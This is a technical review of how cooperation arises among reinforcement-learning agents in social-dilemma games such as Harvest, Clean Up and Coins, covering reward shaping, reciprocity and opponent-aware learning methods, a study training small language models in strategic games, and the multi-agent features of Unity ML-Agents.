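In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had a beam. It took over a small part of the map, drove the others out and harvested there sustainably, while the other eleven stripped most of the rest. On average, the armed agent collected more apples than any of the others. Economists would recognise this as privatisation. An owner who can keep others out has a reason to look after the stock.

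Walls let agents keep others away from apples even when all twelve agents had beams. Rewards were more unequal on maps where the apple patches were in rooms with a single entrance than on maps with several entrances or no walls. The first agent to learn to guard a room could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up when all the rooms were equally rich, but they never did on a map with one richer room.

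### Clean Up and the later versions of Harvest

In Clean Up, which Hughes and colleagues introduced, agents cooperate by doing work rather than by holding back, as they do in the commons game. Five agents earn 1 for each apple they eat in an orchard, and the apples' growth depends on a river some distance away. At each step new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and they stop growing at 40%. Agents can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but they earn nothing for it and can't pick apples while they are at the river. Each episode begins with the river full of waste, so no agent can earn anything until one of them cleans.

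Hughes and colleagues also adapted the commons game to make Harvest. In both games they replaced the removal beam with a fining beam, which subtracts 1 from the reward of the agent that fires it and 50 from the target's. Agents could in principle use it to punish free riders, but selfish learners tend to abandon it. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2022), Wei, Ogura and colleagues observed this in two-agent versions of Clean Up. Their agents fined each other constantly while still acting at random, ended up with negative scores, and quickly learned to stop.

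Hughes and colleagues trained selfish agents with a policy-gradient method, and the agents did badly in both Clean Up and Harvest. In Clean Up, the temptation is to wait in the orchard for someone else to clean, but no apples grow if everyone waits. In Harvest, the temptation is to eat the last apples in a patch before someone else does.

Researchers now use several versions of the harvesting game with quite different regrowth rules. The table gives the probability that an apple grows back in a single step, depending on how many apples are within two squares.

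| Apples nearby | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Guo, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 or more | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

With one apple left nearby, a missing apple takes 100 steps on average to return under the first rule, 200 under the second and 1,000 under the third. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a group that overharvests in the third version has little chance to recover. A collapse in that version therefore doesn't mean that the same agents would have failed in the original.

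### Individual and common reward in nine worlds

The third column of the table comes from SocialJax, whose fast simulations allowed Guo, Shi and colleagues to train agents in nine worlds under both kinds of reward. Agents received either only their own individual rewards or a common reward equal to the group's total. The researchers trained them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The learning curves were almost the same whether the agents shared a policy or had separate networks.

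Four of the worlds need a short description:

- In Coins, two agents collect coins in two colours, one for each agent. Any coin pays 1 to the agent that takes it, but taking a coin in the partner's colour costs the partner 2.
- In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1. Gold pays 8 to each miner, but two to four agents have to strike it within three steps of one another.
- In Gift Refinement, agents collect tokens worth 1 each. A token triples when an agent gives it away, and this can happen twice, so one token can become nine.
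- In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When two agents meet, the mix of tokens each one holds determines its payoff.

Commons Harvest has three versions. The open version has no inner walls, and the closed version has two rooms with one entrance each. In the partnership version, each room has two entrances, so guarding a room takes two agents.

| World | Individual reward | Common reward | Individual as a share of common |
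|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 | 0% |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 420 | 16% |
| Commons Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 342 | 20% |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | 71 | 338 | 21% |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 505 | 21% |
| Coins | 39 | 164 | 24% |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 398 | 58% |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 726 | 61% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 227 | 63% |

Selfish agents did worse than agents with a common reward in every environment, but the size of the gap varied enormously. Agents in Clean Up did even better when they shared only part of their rewards, so the common-reward result is a point of comparison, not an upper limit.

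The low returns mostly reflect real defection. In the three Harvest worlds, selfish agents left one or two apples on the map, compared with about 18 to 24 under the common reward. In Gift Refinement they gave away almost nothing. In Clean Up they cleared about 9 river tiles per episode instead of 110, too few for apples to grow.

In Coins, the selfish agents took about 101 coins in their own colours. Each coin in the wrong colour lowers the pair's total reward by 1, so their total of 39 implies that they also took about 62 of those. That makes 163 coins, almost the same number as under the common reward. The selfish agents were just as good at collecting, and the difference in total reward comes entirely from which coins they took. They took more coins in their own colour than they would have by ignoring colour. This is in their selfish interest, because an agent that picks up its own coin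 prevents its partner from taking it, which would lower the agent's reward.

A high share in the last column can be misleading too. In Mushrooms, selfish agents earned 58% of the total earned by agents trained on the common reward, but ate only a fifth as many blue mushrooms, which reward everyone except the eater. They mainly ate mushrooms that also reward the eater. In Coop Mining, selfish agents did work together. Their score for mining gold was 57% of the score under the common reward, although they got no extra reward for helping a partner. Gold is worth more than iron to every agent that helps to mine it, so part of the cooperation in this world is in each agent's own interest.

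### Do independent learners always defect?

Recent papers still report that selfish agents don't cooperate. For example, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) states that independent deep reinforcement learners "fail to cooperate" in Escape Room, Clean Up and Commons Harvest. The paper's own selfish baseline, which used PPO agents with separate networks and eight seeds per game, supports this more strongly in some games than in others.

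Selfish agents failed to learn to cooperate in Escape Room. Each of five agents chooses at every step whether to stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever, and if at least three agents pull it together, everyone at the door gets 10. The group could earn 17 per episode, but selfish agents earned about zero because they never learned to pull. An agent can't be at the lever and the door at the same time, so the agents that open the door get no reward for it within that episode.

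Selfish agents failed just as reliably in Commons Harvest with seven agents. The selfish groups collected 211 apples, with hardly any variation between seeds, while the most productive agents that cared about each other's rewards collected 744. On average, the selfish agents ate their apples at step 46 of 1,000. They all did about equally badly, with the poorest agent getting 28 apples when an equal share would have been 30.

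Results varied much more in Clean Up with five agents. The selfish groups averaged 248 apples, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 198. That implies a standard deviation of about 237 between seeds, nearly as large as the average. Mohamed and colleagues report that these agents rarely cleaned, but the outcome varied so much between training runs that a single run could have supported very different conclusions.

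Group size also affects whether selfish agents preserve a shared resource. Willis and colleagues trained one selfish agent alone in Commons Harvest and then added others one at a time. Groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing in all five random seeds, but with five to seven agents the harvest collapsed. Their explanation follows Hardin's argument about the shared pasture. Suppose that eating the last apple in a patch deprives the group of 4.5 future apples. If four agents share the loss equally, each loses about 1.1 apples, which is more than the one apple an agent gains by eating it. With five agents, each loses only 0.9, so the agent that eats the last apple comes out ahead.

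Small groups don't always succeed, though. When Wei and colleagues trained pairs of selfish agents in Harvest, the agents' total reward rose to a peak and then fell as they learned to strip the map of apples. These agents learned together from the start, whereas those of Willis and colleagues had first learned individually to look after the apples. That may explain the different results, but the maps and learning algorithms also differed, and Wei and colleagues used only one random seed for this game.

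In Clean Up, when Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents with selfish rewards, one agent did all the cleaning and the other did none. This happened in all ten runs, both in the ordinary game and in a harder version where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Judging by the equality score, the free rider took roughly five sixths of the reward in the harder version. The cleaner still had a selfish reason to work, as in Chicken, because there would have been no apples otherwise. Pairs that received the average of both agents' rewards also split into a cleaner and a free rider in all ten runs, so this division of labour alone doesn't show that agents are selfish.

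Several selfish agents can also share the cleaning without any of them doing it full-time. Willis and colleagues recorded a seven-agent run in which three selfish agents cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left when apples appeared, and went back only when pollution had stopped the apples from growing. Agents that had learned to cooperate through reward sharing also cleaned, but they typically started at a lower level of pollution. The selfish agents cleaned too little and started too late, though this is a milder failure than never cleaning.

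One likely reason the selfish agents of Guo, Shi and colleagues earned nothing in Clean Up is that they had to discover cleaning from scratch. Willis and colleagues had first taught a single agent to clean and harvest in an easier version, where any cleaning made some apples grow, and used its policy as the starting point for the group. Without this training, an agent must clear enough waste, walk to the orchard and eat an apple before it gets any reward that could reinforce cleaning, and other agents may eat the apples first. Starting nearer the river doesn't necessarily solve this. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes a four-agent version in which two agents always began close to the waste, and learners that relied on individual reward still failed.

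A common reward makes it easier for agents to discover what cleaning does, because a cleaner is rewarded as soon as anyone eats. It also removes the temptation to free-ride, so the gap between 0 and 970 in Clean Up reflects both effects. One way to separate them is to train selfish agents that already know how to clean, as Willis and colleagues did. If these agents stop cleaning, the cause is more likely to be the incentive than a failure to discover what cleaning does.

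## Which changes to rewards or learning rules produce cooperation?

If selfish agents have learned how to clean the river but still leave it dirty, the obstacle is their incentives. Researchers can change what earns an agent reward, usually by making the reward depend on how the others fare, or they can keep every reward selfish and change how agents learn from and respond to one another. Both approaches produce cooperation in some games, but they support different explanations of it, because an agent rewarded for others' welfare already has part of the motive that a modeller may want to explain.

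### Inequity aversion

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of people who dislike unequal outcomes, both when they come out behind and when they come out ahead. Hughes and colleagues turned this model into a reward for learning agents. If agent i earns r_i in a group of N, its utility is

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_j-r_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_i-r_j,0).$$

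Here α (no relation to the learning rate) sets how much an agent loses by earning less than others, and β sets how much it loses by earning more. Hughes and colleagues compare the two losses to envy and guilt. For two players, the running Prisoner's Dilemma becomes:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | −4α |
| Player defects | 4 − 4β | 1 |

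Cooperating with a cooperator is better than defecting when 4 − 4β is less than 3, which means β is above 1/4. In a general Prisoner's Dilemma the threshold is (T − R)/(T − S). Defecting is still the better response to a defector, however large β is, because guilt has no effect on a player who is behind. A β above 1/4 therefore removes greed but not fear, which turns the game into a Stag Hunt. With β = 0.5 and no envy (α = 0), a player does better to cooperate if the partner cooperates more than half the time. Raising α to 1 raises that threshold to five sixths.

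Envy therefore makes cooperation harder in a single round. It can help only where an envious agent can act on the others, for example with the fining beam in Clean Up and Harvest.

In those games rewards arrive at different moments, so an agent that has just eaten an apple would look richer than its neighbours for only one step. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time. At each step an agent's total shrinks by a fixed factor, and its new reward is added. Using these totals makes the coefficients hard to compare with those in the table. If the factor is 0.95, for example, an apple adds 1 to the total at first, 0.95 a step later and so on, which sums to 20 over all steps. At β = 0.05, an agent that eats while nobody else does loses 0.05 × 20 = 1 for each apple, which cancels the apple's reward. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with β = 0.05 and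 α = 5.

Each group had five agents. In Clean Up, guilt helped but envy did not. Two of the five guilty agents cleaned consistently, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others, which is the quickest way for an agent to reduce its lead. In Harvest, envy worked better, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the others when they ate too much, and they learned to hold back, although the fines greatly reduced the group's reward.

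The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, which suggests that inequity aversion works partly as an early warning. An agent that strips a patch gets ahead of the others immediately, but stripping it leaves the group with fewer apples only much later. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making this long-term harm easier to learn, rather than from a preference for equality.

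### Does a fair-minded agent assume the conclusion?

With β above 1/4, a player who expects cooperation does best to cooperate because the designer wrote the reward that way. For a similar reason, Hughes and colleagues object to training agents on the group's total reward, saying that it "assumes away the problem of emergent altruism". The same objection applies, less strongly, to inequity aversion.

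They reply that many people do have such preferences, and that evolution may have favoured fairness because it sustains cooperation. In the Dictator game, a volunteer decides how much of a sum of money to give to an anonymous stranger. A purely selfish player would give nothing, but most people give between 10% and 50%. If people inherit a taste for fairness, a modeller can reasonably assume it and study how agents who have it learn to behave.

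No one has yet shown that evolution would produce the preference. Hughes and colleagues left this question open, and other researchers have since tried to evolve agents' reward functions. Guilt seems hard to evolve because guilty agents are easy to exploit and a group cooperates only if most of its members are guilty. A selfish newcomer should therefore do well among them, and selection could then remove guilt unless something protected it.

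Experiments with social rewards can therefore support the conclusion that agents with a particular preference, learning in a particular world, end up cooperating. Such conclusions can be informative, since few people would have predicted that guilt would promote cooperation in one game and envy in the other. They don't explain how cooperation could start among agents that care only about themselves.

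### Rewards for influencing others

Inequity-averse agents need to know what everyone else earns. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by rewarding an agent for changing what others do. Agent k receives a weighted sum of its ordinary reward and an influence reward:

$$c^k = \sum_{j\ne k} D_{KL}\!\left[\,p(a^j\mid a^k,s^j)\;\big\|\;p(a^j\mid s^j)\,\right]$$

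The first distribution is what agent j is likely to do given the action k took. The second is what j would do on average over all the actions k might have taken. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. Suppose agent j heads for the orchard 50% of the time on average, but 90% of the time given what k just did. The influence reward is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The reward is zero if j ignores k.

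The method has three versions. In the basic one, selected agents earn influence rewards that the experimenters calculate from the other agents' policies. In the second, agents earn these rewards through messages. In the third, each agent learns to predict what the others will do and calculates its own influence, so it needs no access to their policies. The table gives the total reward of groups of five, using five seeds and the best settings from a search. The figures for inequity aversion come from earlier experiments by Hughes and colleagues.

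| | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish reward | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with predicted actions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the selfish agents, but none beats inequity aversion in both games.

One run in Clean Up suggests how influence helps. The agent with the influence reward stood still unless it was going after an apple. The other agents could therefore tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their field of view, and they changed course accordingly. In a separate test, an agent could free another from a box or eat apples. It opened the box in 88% of episodes with the influence reward and never with a selfish reward.

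This reward doesn't value anyone's welfare, so the objection about assuming altruism applies less to it. But it can also reward unhelpful influence, such as blocking a doorway. This is less of a risk when agents influence each other through messages, because listeners learn from their own ordinary rewards and have no reason to act on useless messages. Agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Harvest.

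### Altruism combined with fairness

Altruism on its own can produce very unequal groups. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* also tested agents that valued the others' rewards directly. In Clean Up, no group that earned more than 20 in total did so with every member earning something. Wei and colleagues therefore combine altruism with a preference for equality. For two agents their utility is

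$$u = \left(w\,R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-w)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where w is the weight on an agent's own reward. At ρ = 1 this is a weighted average, and as ρ falls, inequality costs more. The rewards in the formula are the discounted future rewards of each agent, whereas inequity aversion looks at what agents have already received.

Wei and colleagues used w = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 in Clean Up. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, these values would give a lone defector a utility of 0.01 and a lone cooperator 0.67, while mutual cooperation would still give 3 and mutual defection 1, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. With the same w and ρ = 1, a lone defector would get 1.2 and a lone cooperator 2.8, so cooperating would be better whatever the partner did. In a single round, the preference for fairness therefore brings back the fear that altruism had removed, because cooperating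 with a defector is again worse than defecting too.

In Clean Up, its benefit comes from how agents divide the work. The table shows Wei and colleagues' results for the harder version, in which the cleaning beam is unreliable. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode.

| Reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Total reward per 1,000-step episode |
|---|---|---|
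| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 310 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0 of 10 | 180 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 140 |
| Selfish | 0 of 10 | 120 |

With a reliable beam, both agents cleaned in only six of ten runs under the combined preference and in three under inequity aversion. This may be because a single cleaner can then keep up with the waste. When Wei and colleagues varied the two coefficients separately, more altruism led to more cleaning, and more fairness spread the cleaning and the rewards more evenly without increasing total work. Too much altruism made the cleaning and the rewards very unequal again.

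The combined preference also did better in two-agent Harvest, with a total reward of 720 per episode compared with 490 for selfish agents, but this result comes from a single seed. In five-agent Harvest, changing the fairness coefficient between 1 and −1 made no significant difference. Equality is easy to reach in Harvest because agents that strip the map together all end up with equally low rewards.

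### Incentives that agents pay one another

Agents can also give each other rewards. In MATE, they exchange tokens of a fixed value x, which changes the payoffs to R + 2x for mutual cooperation, S + x for cooperating alone and T − x for defecting alone. With x = 2, these payoffs in the running Prisoner's Dilemma are 7, 2 and 2, and mutual defection still gives 1, so cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. But if the game's own payoffs are ten times larger and the tokens stay the same, the payoffs in the same order are 34, 2, 38 and 10, and the game is a dilemma again.

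Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, address this weakness with a method called DRIVE, whose incentives grow and shrink with the payoffs:

1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own average reward and sends back the difference.
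3. The reporting agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. A neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent.

Suppose one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator in the running example. The defector reports 4, and the cooperator, whose average is 0, answers −4. The defector ends with 0 and the cooperator with 4, so the exchange in effect swaps T and S. Against a cooperator, cooperating now earns 3 and defecting earns 0. Against a defector, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 1. Cooperating also earns more in any other Prisoner's Dilemma, because R is greater than S and T is greater than P. Altmann and colleagues point out that this makes cooperation the better choice but doesn't prove that agents will learn it.

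Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve, running each method 20 times. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in Coins and Harvest. The researchers then changed the size of all rewards during training. One schedule raised them fivefold, and another shrank them to less than 2% of their original value. MATE's cooperation fell in almost every case, sometimes below that of selfish learners. DRIVE was largely unaffected, except for brief dips under a schedule in which the rewards sometimes came close to zero.

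Inequity aversion also failed in Altmann and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, but this comparison isn't very informative. Their payoff table implies that β must exceed 1/3 to remove greed, but they used 0.05, the value that Hughes and colleagues had found for Clean Up and Harvest.

DRIVE relies on agents taking part honestly. A neighbour that sends a false difference can impose an undeserved penalty. In a pair, a defector that neither reports nor answers keeps its reward of 4, which is more than it would get by cooperating, although Altmann and colleagues argue that staying silent brings no lasting advantage. DRIVE doesn't require agents to care about each other, but as a model of how cooperation arises, it doesn't explain what would make them take part in an exchange that takes away a defector's gains.

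All these methods require someone to choose a reward formula. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) instead infer the reward from examples. Two agents share a tree with 16 apples. The researchers disrupt the game and score how well the group withstands the disruption and recovers. The score combines consumption, remaining apples, inequality and the time agents go without food, so the researchers still decide what counts as a good outcome for the group. They then fit a reward function to give higher totals to episodes with higher scores. Agents that received a mixture of this reward and their individual one depleted the tree less often.

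### Agents that reciprocate

The alternative is to leave an agent's reward selfish and make its partner's behaviour depend on how the agent acts. The classic example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat is simple when each move is plainly cooperation or defection, but in a game world an agent first has to work out whether its partner has defected.

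Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, solve this with an agent that judges its partner's actions by what they are worth. They first train two sets of policies. One learns from the sum of both players' rewards and serves as cooperation, and the other learns from individual rewards and serves as defection. During play, the agent starts with the cooperative policy and does the following:

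1. It simulates the rest of the game twice, once from the action its partner took and once from the action a cooperative partner would have taken. The difference is the partner's gain from deviating.
2. It adds up these gains. As long as the total stays below a threshold, it keeps cooperating.
3. When the total passes the threshold, it defects for long enough to cost the partner more than a chosen multiple of its gain, and then cooperates again.

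In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, a partner gains 1 by defecting once and loses 2 in every round of mutual defection that follows. To make the partner's loss more than three times its gain, the agent has to defect for two rounds.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this agent in Coins and in a version of the video game Pong where scoring earns 1 and costs the other player 2. They compared it with agents that always cooperate or always defect, and with a "grim" agent that defects for good after any action that departs from its cooperative policy. These are the results in Coins:

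| Strategy | Reward when playing itself | Reward against a defector, relative to defecting | Partner's benefit from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Reciprocating agent | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only the reciprocating agent makes cooperation worthwhile for its partner. The grim agent does no better than a defector because two cooperative players may take slightly different routes to the same coin, and it treats the difference as defection.

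Lerer and Peysakhovich also let a selfish agent learn from scratch in Coins with a fixed partner. It learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, but to cooperate with the reciprocating agent. So selfish agents can learn to cooperate if their partners already reciprocate. The designers wrote the switching rule and trained the cooperative policy on the sum of both rewards, so the experiment doesn't show where reciprocity comes from.

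### Shaping what the other agent learns

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced LOLA in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, aiming for reciprocity to emerge from the learning itself. When a LOLA agent updates its policy, it accounts for how its partner is about to update, whereas an independent learner treats its partner as fixed.

Write θ¹ and θ² for the two agents' policy parameters and V¹ and V² for their expected discounted rewards. An ordinary learner changes θ¹ to increase V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA learner tries to increase V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² is the partner's next learning step. If the partner is an ordinary learner with step size η, that step is η∇V², taken with respect to θ². For small steps, the LOLA update with step size δ is

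$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 \;+\; \delta\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\right)^{\!T}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2 .$$

- δ∇V¹, taken with respect to θ¹, is the ordinary update.
- ∇V¹, taken with respect to θ², is how agent 1's reward changes when agent 2's policy changes.
- The double gradient of V² is how agent 1's policy affects the direction in which agent 2 learns.

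The extra term is thus agent 1's potential gain from influencing agent 2's learning. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) stresses that LOLA treats agent 2's learning step as a function of θ¹, so agent 1 can influence that step as well as anticipate it.

In one round of the example Prisoner's Dilemma, the extra term is zero. Cooperating lowers agent 2's reward by the same amount whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 cannot make cooperation more attractive.

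That changes if agent 1 can respond. Suppose agent 2 moves first and gives up its 1 with probability y, so that agent 1 gets 3. Agent 1 then returns the favour with probability q if it has received one, and never otherwise. Apart from constants, the payoffs are V¹ = 3y − qy and V² = −y + 3qy. Agent 2 learns to give more only if q is above 1/3. Take y = 0.5, q = 0.3 and η = 0.1:

- The ordinary gradient for q is −y = −0.5. Returning favours costs something, so an ordinary learner does it less.
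- The extra term is η × (3 − q) × 3 = 0.1 × 2.7 × 3 = 0.81.
- The sum is 0.31, so a LOLA learner returns favours more often, which moves q towards the point where agent 2 learns to give.

Agent 1's reward is entirely selfish throughout. It becomes more generous because that makes agent 2 learn to be more generous to it.

Foerster and colleagues ran the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma 50 times with exact gradients. Pairs of ordinary learners learned to defect, while pairs of LOLA learners mostly played tit-for-tat. The results were similar but noisier when agents had to estimate the gradients from play. LOLA agents also learned to cooperate in a grid world, and earned the highest average return in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against other learning algorithms. A selfish agent paired with an ordinary learner has a reason to switch to LOLA, because it gains by doing so.

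LOLA has two well-known weaknesses. It assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. According to *COLA* (2022), this inconsistency may explain why LOLA can move agents away from stable points where they should stay. LOLA also needs the partner's policy parameters, or an estimate of them from the partner's behaviour. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) compares this to having the other player's private information.

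Their method needs no such access. During training, each agent imagines that both players will repeat their last actions for a random number of steps, and learns from this imagined future as well as from the real one. An exploited agent expects the exploitation to continue, so it quickly starts defecting too. Since exploitation doesn't last, the agents are left to choose between lasting mutual cooperation and lasting mutual defection. The agents learned to cooperate in several repeated matrix games. In a visual version of Coins, though, a separate procedure first extracted a cooperative and a selfish policy, so the agents only had to choose between them.

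### Cooperation from mutual extortion

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method in which agents observe long histories of a partner's behaviour changing as it learns. The agents learn by ordinary trial and error how to influence those changes. They don't need to calculate how the partner's update depends on their own parameters, so the method avoids the second-order derivatives in LOLA's extra term.

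Meulemans and colleagues also explain why such agents cooperate. An agent that accounts for how an ordinary learner adapts can extort it, rewarding it just enough to make it cooperate while keeping the larger share. When two agents try to extort each other, each adapts to the other's pressure by cooperating more. They need some experience with ordinary learners, because this teaches them to extort instead of settling into mutual defection.

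This account requires two kinds of agents, fast learners and slow learners that watch them. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, show that one kind is enough. Their agents are sequence models, which can adapt to a partner during an episode from the history of play, without changing their parameters. Training changes the parameters more slowly, so the same agent is both a fast learner that others can extort and a slow learner that can discover how to extort others.

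The agents played 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They played half of their episodes against another learner and half against a fixed strategy defined by five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had. They learned to cooperate with each other under both a standard policy-gradient method and a new method that predicts the course of the game.

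Two control experiments support the explanation. When agents trained only with other learners, they ended up defecting. They also defected when the experimenters told them at the start who their partner was, which removed the need to adapt during the episode. Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages, with ten seeds:

1. An agent that trained only against the fixed strategies learned to find the best response to each one within an episode.
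2. A new agent that trained against a frozen copy of this agent learned to extort it.
3. Two extorting agents that trained against each other became cooperative.

The experiment by Weis and colleagues comes closest to showing that cooperation can arise among selfish learners. The agents' rewards are selfish, and nobody gives them a cooperative policy or a rule for reciprocating. But the result depends on the experimenters' choice of partners, and some of the random strategies reward cooperation. It also comes from a two-player game in which cooperation is a single labelled action. Either this work or LOLA can support the claim that self-interest can lead to cooperation, provided the claim includes the conditions the agents needed: repeated play, a policy that can respond to the partner and, for Weis and colleagues, a varied population.

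### Language models trained in social dilemmas

Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, trained two small language models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, in an eight-round Prisoner's Dilemma, an auction, two negotiation games and a simplified form of poker. The models first learned to imitate about 32,000 example games played by expert strategies such as tit-for-tat. They were then trained by reinforcement learning, where the reward was their payoff minus penalties for being exploitable, colluding with a partner, and harming others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the penalty for harming others is the amount by which the players' joint reward falls short of the best possible.

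Imitation made the models too cooperative and easier to exploit. Reinforcement learning corrected this, and the trained models scored better on safety than the original ones in four of the five games. In a preliminary experiment with the Prisoner's Dilemma, the exploitability score fell only slightly, from about 0.33 to 0.312, after 35 training steps.

A technical detail affects how to interpret these results. The training method compares several attempts at the same game and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If u is an attempt's payoff, ū the average payoff and P a penalty that applies equally to all attempts, the comparison gives

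$$(u - P) - (\bar u - P) = u - \bar u .$$

A penalty that is the same for every attempt cancels out and has no effect on learning. Arumugam and colleagues recognise this and describe calculating exploitability separately for each attempt. They don't describe doing so for collusion or costs to others, and their formulas use the same values of these penalties for every attempt. If training followed that description, the models learned to earn high payoffs and avoid exploitation, but the penalty for harming the group did not affect what they learned.

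## What does Unity ML-Agents provide for multi-agent training?

Most of the game worlds described so far are flat grids that researchers wrote for a particular kind of experiment. Unity is a commercial game engine, a program for building video games, and its worlds usually have three dimensions, simulated physics and continuous movement. ML-Agents is Unity's toolkit for training characters in these games with reinforcement learning. Its specialised multi-agent trainer is meant for teams with a common goal, so anyone studying social dilemmas has to know which parts of the toolkit to leave out.

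### From a scene to a trained policy

A game in Unity takes place in a scene, which contains objects such as walls, apples and characters. Scripts in the programming language C# control what the objects do. To make a character learn, a developer attaches a component called an Agent to it. Unity's *ML-Agents Theory* describes the parts involved, which work together as follows:

1. The Agent collects observations through its sensors.
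2. A communicator sends them to a Python program that runs outside Unity.
3. The policy network in the Python program chooses an action and sends it back.
4. The Agent's script carries out the action, for example by moving the character, and adds any reward.
5. A trainer, also in Python, uses the collected experience to improve the policy.

Each Agent is linked to a Behavior, which has a name and specifies the format of the observations and actions. A Behavior can still be learning, use a trained network or follow hand-written rules. Hand-written rules let a researcher pair a learner with a partner that always cooperates, for instance. After training, Unity can run the network without Python.

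Sensors can supply plain numbers, camera images, a grid of the objects around the agent, or rays that report what they hit and how far away it is. According to Unity's *Agents*, a ray sensor produces

$$\text{stacks} \times (1 + 2 \times \text{rays per side}) \times (\text{object types} + 2)$$

numbers. In Unity's two-against-two soccer game, each player has 11 forward rays that distinguish six types of object, and it keeps the last three observations. That makes 3 × 11 × 8 = 264 numbers, and three backward rays add another 72.

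Unity ML-Agents can give an agent a short memory by keeping earlier observations, which Unity calls stacking. An agent in a social dilemma needs memory to reciprocate, because its policy must depend on what its partner did before. For longer memories, the toolkit provides recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next.

Developers set rewards in their own scripts. Unity advises keeping the reward an agent receives from one decision to the next between −1 and 1, since larger values can make training unstable. The fine of 50 that Hughes and colleagues used in Clean Up and Harvest is far outside this range. A researcher rebuilding those games could divide every reward by 50, which keeps the incentives the same but reduces the reward for an apple to 0.02.

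### Versions and maintenance

In mid-August 2026, the latest version of ML-Agents in Unity's package registry was 4.1.0, released on 29 July. Both it and its predecessor, 4.0.3 from April 2026, require Unity 6000.0 (the first release of Unity 6) or later. Unity's *ML Agents* lists 4.0.3 as the release for the Unity 6.4 editor. The Python side needs Python 3.10.12 or later, according to Unity's *Upgrading*.

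Unity still maintains the toolkit and released four updates in the eleven months after version 4.0.0 came out in August 2025, but the multi-agent features are older. Unity's *Changelog* dates the team trainer, MA-POCA, to March 2021, the interface to the PettingZoo library to March 2022, and the plugin for custom trainers to November 2022. Later releases mostly fix bugs and keep the package compatible with other software, and none adds another multi-agent trainer.

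Some ML-Agents bugs could affect results. Until a fix in January 2022, agents might not receive all the states of teammates that had left the game. Version 4.1.0 fixed an error in stacking certain image-like observations and another in training with recurrent memory using SAC, one of the toolkit's two general algorithms. Researchers should therefore report which version they used.

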